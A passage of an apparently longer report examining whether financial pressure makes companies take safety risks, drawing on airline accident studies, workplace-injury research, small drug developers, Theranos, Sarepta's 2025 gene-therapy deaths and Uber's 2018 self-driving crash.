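| Caution | Yes | No, it may make the company less careful | Far from bankruptcy | It has little to hide |
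| Routine | In some departments but not others | Not much, because deadlines and targets remain | Near a target | Sometimes, but more often it gets lost between departments |

Accident statistics can test only the predictions about cash and about when risk is highest, because they don't record what anyone believed or concealed. A link between cash and safety could also have a simpler explanation than any of the four views, since an airline that is short of money may want to replace worn parts but be unable to pay for them.

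### Profit and accidents at American airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Accidents were events that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. The average airline had about 1.3 accidents a year, and a fatal one about every six years.

Rose measured profitability by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and taxes. Accidents reduce profits in the year they happen, so Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin.

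Because accidents are rare and come in whole numbers, Rose used a Poisson model, a standard tool for counts of rare events. In this model, the number of accidents an airline can expect in a year is

departures × exp(*b* × last year's margin + other factors).

The other factors included the average length of the airline's flights, its experience, and whether it was based in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high. The model also allowed for changes that affected every airline in a given year, such as better technology.

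Rose estimated *b* at −0.969, which means that a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. An airline with 75,000 departures a year would have one fewer accident every 53 years, a difference too small to detect in any single airline's record. Even with 35 airlines, the estimate is uncertain. If profit made no difference, chance would produce a link at least this strong about 7% of the time.

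Good managers may make their airlines both more profitable and safer. Rose tested this by comparing each airline with itself over time. Suppose one airline always has a 10% margin and a low accident rate, while another always has a 2% margin and a high accident rate. Profit and safety are linked across the two airlines, but Rose's comparison would show no link because neither airline changes. It would show one only if the same airline tended to have more accidents after years of low profit.

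Rose found such a link, and it was stronger and more precisely estimated than the original one. Lasting differences in managers' ability therefore can't explain it. A change of managers could still explain it, if the new ones were worse at both making money and keeping aircraft safe.

The link between higher profit and fewer accidents was strongest at small airlines. When Rose compared each airline with itself over time, the estimates implied that a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with about 19% fewer accidents at airlines with under 75,000 departures a year, and about 13% fewer at medium-sized ones. At the six largest, which included United and Delta, profit had no clear effect.

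These differences between small and large airlines could be due to chance, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazards that don't end in an accident and are far more common. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines. Large airlines reported more incidents when they earned more, and this difference between small and large airlines was very unlikely to be due to chance.

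Incident figures depend partly on how honestly airlines report. If struggling airlines report a smaller share of their incidents, as one might suspect, the figures understate the link between low profits and incidents. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, also found that lower profits went with worse safety, especially at smaller regional airlines.

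The results suggest that small airlines are not especially careful when money is short, although on the caution view they should be, because they are less likely to survive a crash. However, Rose points out that large airlines may find it easier to raise money and may face closer FAA supervision, so small airlines might have more accidents in lean years because they have less money for safety and more freedom to cut safety spending. Rose's data couldn't separate the effects of a money shortage from those of limited liability or reputation.

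### The peak near the target

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 915 accidents at 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. The accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a parked plane. Madsen found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and that the likelihood fell by 7% for every 10% that profits were above or below it. He found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

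A researcher who fits a straight line to the data could miss this pattern. By Madsen's estimate, an airline that has five accidents per million departures when its profits are exactly on target would have about four when they are 30% above or below the target. The best straight line through these three points is flat, so the researcher would conclude that profit doesn't matter. With a different sample, the researcher would find that accidents increase with profit if most of the airlines were below target, and decrease with profit if most were above. Madsen thinks this is why earlier studies contradicted each other.

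An airline slightly behind its target can catch up by spending less on safety, whereas one far behind can't and one far ahead doesn't need to. The students one word short of their goal behaved similarly. Madsen doubts that airline managers consciously decide to save on safety and thinks they take the extra risk without noticing, but the accident figures can't show whether that is true.

The peak near the target fits the routine view best, while the lower risk at airlines far below target somewhat supports the caution view. In March and Shapira's model, risk rises at first as a company falls behind, but Madsen did not find this.

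An airline can also be near its target while close to bankruptcy. Madsen describes the safest airlines as those doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. If an airline's recent results set its target, one that loses $50 million two years in a row is on target in the second year. Some of the airlines near their targets, where accidents peaked, may therefore have been in serious financial trouble.

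A similar pattern appears in other industries. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured each year in the first group, compared with one in 27 in the second, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. After allowing for other differences, they found that injury rates were 5–15% higher in periods when a company just met its forecast.

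The extra injuries were associated with unusual spending cuts and heavier workloads. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel report that the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. They conclude that managers lose sight of safety while trying to meet earnings forecasts, and that these conditions remind them of it. But managers who knowingly traded safety for profit would also be more careful where injuries cost more, so the finding fits the view that managers gamble with safety about as well.

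Attention from the stock market isn't always harmful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, especially when their own oversight is weak.

### Newer evidence from airlines

*Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry* (Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues, 2020) studied 110 airlines in 26 countries and found that the more profitable ones had fewer accidents. Debt and liquidity, which reflect bankruptcy risk more directly, were linked to accidents in only some of the models.

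Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, in *Flying safe* (2025), examined 372 airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. The average airline had an accident about once in 26 years. In a model with financial and national factors, airlines with profit margins 7.8 percentage points higher had about 10% fewer accidents, close to Rose's result. But when they added information about each airline's directors and chief executive, the estimate shrank to about a tenth of its size, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. Airlines with better-qualified directors had fewer accidents, so good management is again a plausible explanation for the link between profits and safety.

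The result may have changed in the larger model because the sample did, though. Many airlines had no data on their boards, so this model used only 489 yearly observations instead of 2,350. Both models also held maintenance spending constant, which hides part of the effect if airlines have more accidents after bad years because they cut maintenance. More maintenance spending went with fewer accidents in both models. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024), a shorter article on the same 372 airlines, presents the link with profit as a main finding, but the fuller results support it less firmly.

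Stamolampros avoided the problem of good and bad managers by looking at the whole US airline industry month by month from 1990 to 2014. A 10% increase in the price of jet fuel, which no airline controls, was followed three months later by 8–9% more accidents and serious incidents. A typical month had five, so this is almost one more every two months. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market were also associated with more accidents.

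Stamolampros then examined whether managers' decisions or unhappy employees were responsible for the accidents. When fuel prices and interest rates rose, inspectors found more violations of workplace safety rules at airlines. These violations helped to explain the accidents, but employees' ratings of their airlines on Glassdoor did not. This points toward managers, although the ratings covered less than seven years. The effect of fuel prices was clear only after a delay of exactly three months, so it may be less reliable than the effects of interest rates and volatility. The figures also combine all airlines, so we can't tell whether the financially weakest ones had the extra accidents.

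### What happens when companies get more cash

Workers get hurt much more often than aircraft crash, so Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) had far more data for *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*. They used injury records from 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt was higher by about 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. This effect is larger than the one earlier researchers had estimated for government inspections that led to fines. Injuries were not linked to debt in later years, so they probably weren't causing the debt.

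Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked for events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, Congress temporarily let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. When credit became scarce in 2007 and 2008, companies whose debts happened to fall due had trouble replacing them. When oil prices rose, oil companies had more money to spend on their other businesses.

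Injuries generally fell where companies gained cash and rose where they lost it, especially at companies with a lot of debt. The results imply that a typical increase in cash flow would reduce a company's injury rate by about 8–12%. The oil comparison involved only 19 companies, but a hidden cause is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all three cases.

This is good evidence that money itself affects safety, as both the belief view and the gamble view predict. Cohn and Wardlaw prefer a simpler explanation, that companies short of cash tend to cut safety spending because it pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure.

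Whether more money makes a company safer depends partly on whether it also gives the company more reason to hurry. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American metal mines and found that injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially when metal prices rose. A high price brings in cash, but it also makes every hour of lost production more expensive. When mines received extra cash without this incentive to produce more, injuries fell. An investor who gives a developer money and promises it a much higher valuation for reaching a milestone early may have both effects, and the incentive to hurry may outweigh the benefit of the cash.

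### Low profit and the danger of closing

Most of these companies were at grade 1 (commercial pressure). An airline with a low margin is usually not close to shutting down. Of Rose's 35 airlines, 11 left the industry before 1986, but most of those left through a merger or takeover.

Measures of how close a firm is to failure give less consistent results. Khadivar and colleagues found no clear link between accidents and a score that predicts bankruptcy from a company's accounts. In Rose's data, small airlines with more working capital, and therefore more money to pay their bills, reported more incidents, a result that Rose found difficult to interpret. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, a 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues found some evidence that debt affected accident rates, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. The owners of those airlines have the least to lose, so under the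 gamble view, debt should matter there.

Other evidence suggests that financially weak airlines do take some precautions. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that less profitable airlines were more likely than profitable ones to sell aircraft after a crash and replace them with models that had a better reputation. Among airlines with good safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55%, and those with high profits by 29%. The researchers think managers of financially weak airlines feared another accident would put their companies out of business.

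Such airlines may also have sold aircraft because they needed the cash. But they were most inclined to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was worst, which suggests they cared about what passengers could see. Passengers know which aircraft they are flying on, but not whether the airline has postponed its maintenance. A weak airline may be careful about visible risks and still save money in ways that create hidden ones, as we would expect from Klein and Leffler's argument about reputation.

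A company that has broken the terms of its loans is closer to losing its funding than one that has only had a bad year. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety worsens after such a breach, when lenders gain more control, and attributes this to the lenders' pressure to cut costs. In Gilje's study of oil companies, strict loan conditions were associated with less risky exploration. Lenders may therefore discourage a struggling company from taking risks with their money while making it more dangerous for its workers.

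Caution can also make a company less likely to survive. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* covers more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years, and those that provided a safe workplace were generally more likely to close. Companies that continued under a new owner did not count as closures, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. The higher closure rate is evidence against the caution view, at least for injuries that customers rarely hear about.

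Company closures can also distort accident statistics. If careful companies that are short of money tend to close, the struggling companies that remain will be the less careful ones. They will then have more accidents than healthy companies even if financial strain has not changed how any of them behave. Comparing each company with itself over time, as Rose did, reduces this problem.

The effects in these studies are mostly around 5–12%, but they could be larger at a company that depends on one milestone. The FAA sets minimum standards that limit how much an airline can save on safety, and a developer of a new technology may face few such rules. An airline also saves money through many small decisions about maintenance and training. Each increases the risk only slightly, and the airline can reverse them when profits recover. A company that depends on one milestone may have to take most of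 its risk in one decision, when it releases the product.

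## Drug companies with a single product

Small drug companies depend on a single milestone far more often than airlines do, because many have one drug in development and no sales. The law also sets their milestones. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, the company normally has to test it on people in three phases. Phase I is a small trial, mainly of safety. Phase II tests the drug's effectiveness in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III may involve thousands. Each phase has dates and a recorded result, and the records cover drugs that companies dropped as well as those they sold, which avoids much of the selection problem with accident files. Small companies also run most of the trials. Conter and Ion (2025) found that the 20 largest drug companies sponsored only 20% of the trials in their data. They also found that a drug took about six years on average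 to get from Phase I to approval.

### Reluctance to drop the only drug

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing on people between 1990 and 2002. Established companies, which had drugs on the market or close to it, were developing 139 of them. Early-stage companies, with annual revenue of no more than $30 million, were developing the other 96. The table also divides the early-stage companies into those with less than $30 million in cash and those with more.

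| | Established | All early-stage | Early-stage, little cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 96 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 45% | 61% | 51% | 76% |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 35% | 14% | 25% | 3% |

Early-stage companies were more likely than established ones to continue after Phase I, but their drugs then did worse. In Phase II trials, tumors shrank in an average of 12% of patients for established companies and 6% for early-stage companies. Among the trials that started soonest, the gap could have been due to chance, but it became clearer once Guedj and Scharfstein adjusted for the type and stage of cancer and for earlier treatment. Among drugs that reached Phase II within two years, 29% of those from established companies eventually won approval, compared with 8.5% of those from early-stage companies.

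Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that the early-stage companies' drugs were long shots with bigger payoffs, which might have justified persisting with them. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and the few drugs from early-stage companies that reached the market earned an average of $13 million in their first year, compared with $100 million for the established companies' drugs.

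Guedj and Scharfstein think managers are reluctant to abandon the project that keeps them employed. In their model, a manager continues to Phase II when

*p* × *X* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*,

where *p* is the chance that the trial succeeds, *X* is what success would be worth, *I* is the cost of the trial, and *A* is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now. The remaining term, *b*, is what the manager personally gains by continuing. Shareholders would want the manager to ignore it.

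Suppose the trial costs $25 million, success would be worth $200 million, and the company could sell the drug today for $5 million. Shareholders should want to continue only if the chance of success is at least 15%. A manager for whom keeping the project alive is worth an extra $20 million would continue even if the chance were only 5%. Managers at an established company have less reason to favor any particular drug, because they can work on another one.

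Guedj and Scharfstein note that *b* can also stand for excessive optimism. Their results could therefore reflect managers who overestimate the drug or managers who know it is weak but want to keep their jobs.

### Why more cash made it worse

The early-stage companies with more cash took 31 of their 41 drugs into Phase II, and only one of the 31 went on to Phase III. This fits poorly with the gamble view. Under the launch-or-wait rule, a company rushes because it may not survive a delay, so the companies with the least money should be the most reckless. Here, the companies that could best afford to stop and start again were the least willing to. Having only one project seems to have been a bigger problem than running out of money.

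A defender of the gamble view could reply that the poorer companies wanted to continue but couldn't afford to. A Phase II trial cost about $23.5 million on average at the time, which was most or all of what they had. Guedj and Scharfstein had predicted that a lack of cash would stop weak trials. In the example, if the drug has a 10% chance of success, a $25 million trial has an expected payoff of only $20 million, so investors won't fund all of it. A company that already has $15 million can still run the trial, because it needs only $10 million more and can offer investors a share of the expected payoff that is worth more than they put in.

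The results partly test this reply. If a lack of money had stopped trials regardless of merit, the poorer companies' remaining drugs should have been as weak as the richer companies'. But seven of the poorer companies' 28 Phase II drugs went on to Phase III, so someone seems to have been picking the better ones. The study can't show whether investors refused to fund the rest or managers were careful with their last few million dollars. The reply therefore saves the gamble view from being refuted, but it doesn't explain why richer companies pressed on with weak drugs.

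These numbers are small, and the cash was not randomly assigned. Investors may have given the most money to companies with fashionable but weak drugs. Inexperience is a less likely explanation, because the richer and poorer early-stage companies were both new to drug development.

Cash reduced injuries in Cohn and Wardlaw's study of workplaces but did harm here. Companies can make workplaces safer by spending cash on repairing machines or training workers, whereas the sensible course with a weak drug is to stop, which saves money. A shortage of cash restrains a drug company only because it can't afford the next trial. It may not restrain a developer that can bring money in by releasing an unfinished product.

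The study also measured whether drugs worked, not how dangerous they were. Its results therefore don't show that early-stage companies misjudged side effects, although patients in a trial of a weak drug still face them.

### Commitment and risk at larger companies

Companies with many drugs can also find it hard to drop one. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, studied 11,228 drug projects at US companies, each for one drug and one disease. All the projects had met the goals of their latest trial, in Phase I or II. On average, these trials finished almost a year later than planned.

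Companies were less likely to drop a drug after a long delay, even though a delay shortens the time the drug can be sold under patent and so should make it less attractive. A typical increase in delay reduced the chance of stopping by about four percentage points, from an average of 31%.

To rule out the possibility that companies spend longer on the drugs they consider most promising, Guenzel and Liu looked at delays caused by hospitals becoming busier with other trials. These delays had a similar effect, although they were unrelated to measures of the drugs' quality. The effect was about twice as large when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the trial. It was also stronger when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. So people seem to become committed to projects they have started and whose failure would embarrass them.

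Guenzel and Liu also found that when a delay of this kind had kept a drug in development and the drug later reached the market, each extra month of delay was associated with about 1% more reports of harmful side effects, though this could easily have been due to chance. Some patients may have benefited, because a six-month delay raised a rare-disease drug's chance of reaching the market by 1.5 percentage points, from a little over 10%. But companies whose trials were a year late started about one fewer new project over the following year.

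The average company in this study had 136 projects, and the results hardly changed when Guenzel and Liu left out companies with ten or fewer. This supports the routine view, because people at secure companies also cling to projects. But the study doesn't show whether they do so less than people at companies with only one project.

Cash affects whether companies start risky projects, as well as whether they refuse to stop them. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, compared the chemical structure of each new drug with that of all earlier candidates. Drugs unlike any earlier candidate were riskier investments. A typical increase in novelty was associated with a 24% lower chance of approval, but also with patents worth about 10% more.

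They then looked at what happened when Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, began to cover prescription drugs. The companies that gained most sold a lot of drugs to older people and had many years left on their patents for those drugs. These companies then developed more novel drugs, including drugs for children, so they weren't simply following the new demand from older patients. Among listed companies, those that had held little cash responded strongly, while those with plenty didn't.

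Companies short of cash had therefore been avoiding risk, much like the indebted oil companies that Gilje studied. This is evidence against gambling for resurrection, although many of the companies were large and none was necessarily close to failure. "Risk" here means the risk that a drug won't win approval, and a chemically new drug is not necessarily more dangerous to patients.

Together with Guedj and Scharfstein's results, this suggests that a shortage of money makes drug companies more careful about starting risky projects, while having only one project makes them reluctant to stop it.

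### Theranos and the Walgreens launch

Theranos, a California start-up, promised to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. It did not need FDA approval for most of them, because the agency generally let laboratories sell tests they designed and ran themselves.

In September 2013, Theranos began testing customers' blood at a Walgreens pharmacy in Palo Alto, and it later expanded to about 40 Walgreens stores, nearly all in Arizona. Prosecutors later told a jury that its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had run out of time and money by the launch, and the company's financial controller testified that it had been spending up to $2 million a week. Theranos's heavy dependence on the launch puts it close to grade 3.

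Insiders had warned that the tests weren't ready. The laboratory's director, Adam Rosendorff, testified that he had asked Holmes shortly before the launch to postpone it. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, testified that staff deleted outlying results so that the company's machines would pass their quality checks, much like the team in the earlier example that leaves out inconvenient failures. Cheung and a colleague, Tyler Shultz, raised their concerns inside the company in 2014, and Cheung wrote to federal regulators the following year. In January 2016, the agency that inspects US laboratories concluded that failings at Theranos's California laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos later voided two years of results from its own machines.

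In a 2018 complaint, the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Theranos had raised more than $700 million from investors with false claims about its technology and business. According to the complaint, Theranos used its own analyzer for only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests it offered and ran most tests on other manufacturers' machines. It also forecast more than $100 million in revenue for 2014 but earned little more than $100,000. Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

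In January 2022, a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors, acquitted her on four counts about patients, and couldn't agree on three others. Another jury convicted the company's former president, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both investors and patients. An appeals court upheld the convictions in February 2025.

The verdicts are strong evidence that a company desperate for money deliberately concealed its problems, as the gamble view predicts. They are weaker evidence about how dangerous Holmes thought the tests were, because people can lie to investors about how well a product works today and still believe it will work soon. Holmes testified that she believed in the technology, and the jury acquitted her of defrauding patients, but an acquittal doesn't show that her belief was sincere.

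### Sarepta in 2025

Sarepta Therapeutics was less dependent on one product. It sold four treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited, eventually fatal disease that gradually destroys the muscles. But one of them, a gene therapy called Elevidys, accounted for $282 million of the company's $513 million in product sales in the second quarter of 2025 (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2025).

Elevidys is a single infusion of a modified virus that carries a gene into patients' muscles, and it can't be undone. Sarepta was using the same kind of virus in experimental therapies for another muscle disease, limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. In 2025, the public learned of four deaths among patients who had received Elevidys or the experimental therapies.

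| Patient | Therapy | Cause of death | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy with Duchenne who could not walk | Elevidys | Liver failure | March |
| Another boy with Duchenne who could not walk | Elevidys | Liver failure | June |
| A 51-year-old man with limb-girdle dystrophy | An experimental therapy in a Phase I trial | Liver failure | July 17 |
| An 8-year-old boy in Brazil with Duchenne | Elevidys | Unrelated to the therapy, authorities concluded | Late July |

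After the second death, Sarepta stopped shipping Elevidys for patients who could not walk. By then, its sales had fallen by a quarter from $375 million in the first three months of the year, according to Xtalks' *Sarepta Cuts 36% of Workforce and Finally Agrees to FDA Request*.

On July 16, Sarepta announced that it would cut about 500 jobs, or 36% of its staff. It said it had about $850 million in cash and investments, and that the cuts would help it keep access to a $600 million credit facility and repay debts due in 2027. Sarepta also said that Elevidys would carry a prominent warning about liver failure and that it was pausing most of its limb-girdle therapies. The announcement did not mention the man who had died after receiving one of those therapies.

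Sarepta had reported the patient's illness to the FDA on June 20 and his death on July 3. Investors and the public found out two weeks later from BioCentury's *Third death from a Sarepta gene therapy* (2025). Stock analysts then demanded more openness (Fierce Biotech, *Analysts demand transparency after Sarepta's roundabout disclosure of 3rd patient death*).

The next day, July 18, the FDA suspended Sarepta's limb-girdle trials and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused. In a statement that evening, it said it saw no new or changed signs of danger in patients who could walk. It also said that the man had been treated for a different disease, with a different dose of a product made by a different process, and that it had reported his death to the FDA on time. The following day, the company added that it had informed clinicians and patient group leaders too.

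On July 21, Sarepta gave in to the FDA's request to suspend US shipments of Elevidys, citing the need for a good working relationship with the agency (BioSpace, *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*). By July 30, it had resumed shipments to patients who could walk, on the FDA's recommendation (AABB, *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation*, 2025). The FDA later restricted the therapy to those patients.

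Sarepta could afford a short pause because Elevidys was bringing in about $22 million a week and the company had $850 million. Losing Elevidys for good would have been far more serious, because the other three treatments brought in about $920 million a year and Sarepta planned to spend $800–900 million a year on research, sales and administration, before manufacturing costs and debt repayments. A pause therefore put it at grade 1, but a permanent withdrawal might have moved it to grade 3. In August, Sarepta reduced the debt due in 2027 by exchanging about $700 million of it for cash, shares and $602 million of new debt due in 2030, according to its lawyers, Ropes & Gray (2025). A year later, Elevidys sales were still falling and Sarepta had hired a new chief executive, according to Fidler (2026) in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*.

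If the gamble view is right, a company will hide bad news above all from whoever can stop its product. Sarepta told the regulator about the death, but investors learned of it from the press. The company needed investors' confidence on July 16, so it had a motive to stay silent. It may also have thought the death had little relevance to a plan that shelved the therapy. The FDA's recommendation to resume shipments suggests that Sarepta's view of the risk to patients who could walk was at least defensible. The company's slowness to inform investors is harder to defend, even if it was right about that risk.

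### What the approval step prevented

The approval requirement kept most of the weak cancer drugs off the market. Of the 59 early-stage drugs that went quickly into Phase II, only five were on sale by the time Guedj and Scharfstein checked. The companies' optimism still cost their shareholders money and exposed trial patients to drugs that probably wouldn't help them. The requirement works whether managers have deceived themselves or are knowingly gambling, because either way they need results that satisfy the regulator.

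FDA review works only if companies report their results honestly. In November 2026, the agency rejected Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy for the second time since 2025 and accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" that had compromised its findings, according to *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026). A company whose violations went unnoticed might have won approval.

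Approval comes too late to protect people in trials, such as the man who died after receiving Sarepta's experimental therapy. The FDA can suspend a trial, and many trials have an independent monitoring board that can recommend stopping, but both usually act only after signs of harm appear.

Trials can also miss rare dangers. If a therapy kills one patient in 500, a trial with 150 patients has about a 74% chance of seeing no deaths from it. In some cases the FDA approves a drug before its maker has shown that it helps patients. Elevidys made patients' muscles produce a protein that was reasonably likely to help, so the FDA had allowed it for patients who could not walk and required Sarepta to confirm the benefit later. Both boys who died of liver failure were in this group.

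Once a product is on sale, a regulator that wants to stop sales quickly may need the company's cooperation. Sarepta kept Elevidys available for three days after the FDA asked it to stop. Approval also doesn't ensure that the public hears about problems. The FDA had known about the third death for two weeks before the press reported it. Approval did not protect most of Theranos's customers, because their tests didn't require it.

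## Self-driving cars at Uber, Cruise and Tesla

Developers of self-driving cars face fewer official checks than drug companies do. When one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, no federal agency oversaw the testing of such cars, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Uber largely decided for itself when its cars were safe enough for public roads.

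### How much depended on self-driving

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had more than 1,000 employees and depended on Uber for money. Sources told Business Insider in 2018 that the unit was spending $600 million a year, and others put the figure closer to $1 billion. Uber lost nearly $1 billion in one quarter that year, so closing the unit would have been an obvious way to save money. This was a grade 2 case because only the unit's survival was at stake, not the company's.

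Cruise was also at grade 2. General Motors owned about 79% of it and told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In the first nine months of 2023, Cruise lost about $1.9 billion, or $7 million a day, which GM could afford.

Tesla is harder to place, but it belongs at grade 1 (commercial pressure), even though the sums involved are enormous. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in a 2022 interview that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being worth a lot of money and being worth basically nothing. Taken literally, that would put Tesla at grade 3, but Tesla sold about 1.6 million cars in 2025, and a company can keep selling cars after its share price collapses.

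Musk also has a personal stake. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award that could give him shares worth up to about $1 trillion. He receives all of it only if Tesla reaches a series of targets, including one million robotaxis in commercial operation and ten million active subscriptions to its self-driving software. Neither of these two targets includes a limit on crashes.

### Six seconds in Tempe

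On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software was approaching at about 44 mph, with one operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

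| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Saw no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Expected it to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | Expected it to stay still or to travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Expected it to stay still, then to travel along the next lane |
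| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Recognized an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The car first detected the pedestrian from about 350 feet away, more than twice the distance it needed to stop. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it treated her as a new object and couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. The software could recognize pedestrians, but its designers had not designed it to account for the possibility that they might cross away from a crosswalk.

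Uber built in the one-second delay deliberately. It told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it didn't alert the operator that the wait had begun. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

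A rough calculation shows what this cost. If the car had braked at the software's limit as soon as it recognized the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39 mph. (This assumes that the brakes reached full force at once, so the real speed would have been higher.)

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent test on a closed course also found that a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed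 its radars' frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on.

### The person behind the wheel

Because both automatic safeguards were limited or switched off, safety depended on the operator. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's unit contributed through poor risk assessment and weak supervision, which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture".

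Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make the recording easier. It told investigators that this let it put more test cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that the change made the remaining operator's job harder and removed a safeguard.

Uber had reason to know that operators might not pay attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones and fired nine of them. Every car had a camera pointed at the operator, but managers seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash. Like the participants who didn't click to see a stranger's payoff, the managers could easily have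 found out more.

The unit had engineers who worked on technical safety, but no manager responsible solely for the safety of road tests and no formal safety plan. Different departments worked from different assumptions. Uber used motorized dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators said they met such pedestrians routinely. Yet the software had no category for what those pedestrians were trying to do. The routine view predicts this kind of divided information.

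Uber's earlier record was also reassuring. Since September 2016, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The cars had also driven the route where Herzberg died about 50,000 times. As with the shuttle's seals, many trips without a disaster could make the system seem safer than it was.

### A ride for the new chief executive

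The official findings explain how the crash happened but include less about why managers accepted these risks. Insiders gave Business Insider an explanation. The publication interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal emails and meeting notes. The employees' accounts of their leaders' motives are allegations.

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in 2017, and news reports suggested that he should close the self-driving unit. According to insiders, the unit's leaders feared that he would, and planned to impress him with a demonstration ride around April 2018. They also planned a big public demonstration for the end of that year. Several employees said that directors earned around $1 million a year, so the leaders had a lot of personal income to lose.

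In November 2017, a product manager circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in the year-end demonstration. Some engineers were alarmed and said that the quickest way to make a ride smoother was to make the car ignore some of what it detected, which was dangerous because the software often couldn't tell a real obstacle from a false one.

Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They said this was for safety, because sudden maneuvers could startle other drivers and the operator should already have taken over in a real emergency. One employee told Business Insider that gentler reactions might also make the ride smoother. A few weeks later, the engineers restored some of the ability to swerve, but not the hard braking.

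The timing fits the allegation that the demonstration influenced the decision, but the email and Uber's statement to investigators both describe a real technical problem. A car that brakes hard for a shadow can cause a rear-end collision. If the demonstration did influence the leaders, it may have led them to accept a reasonable argument too readily, as motivated reasoning usually does.

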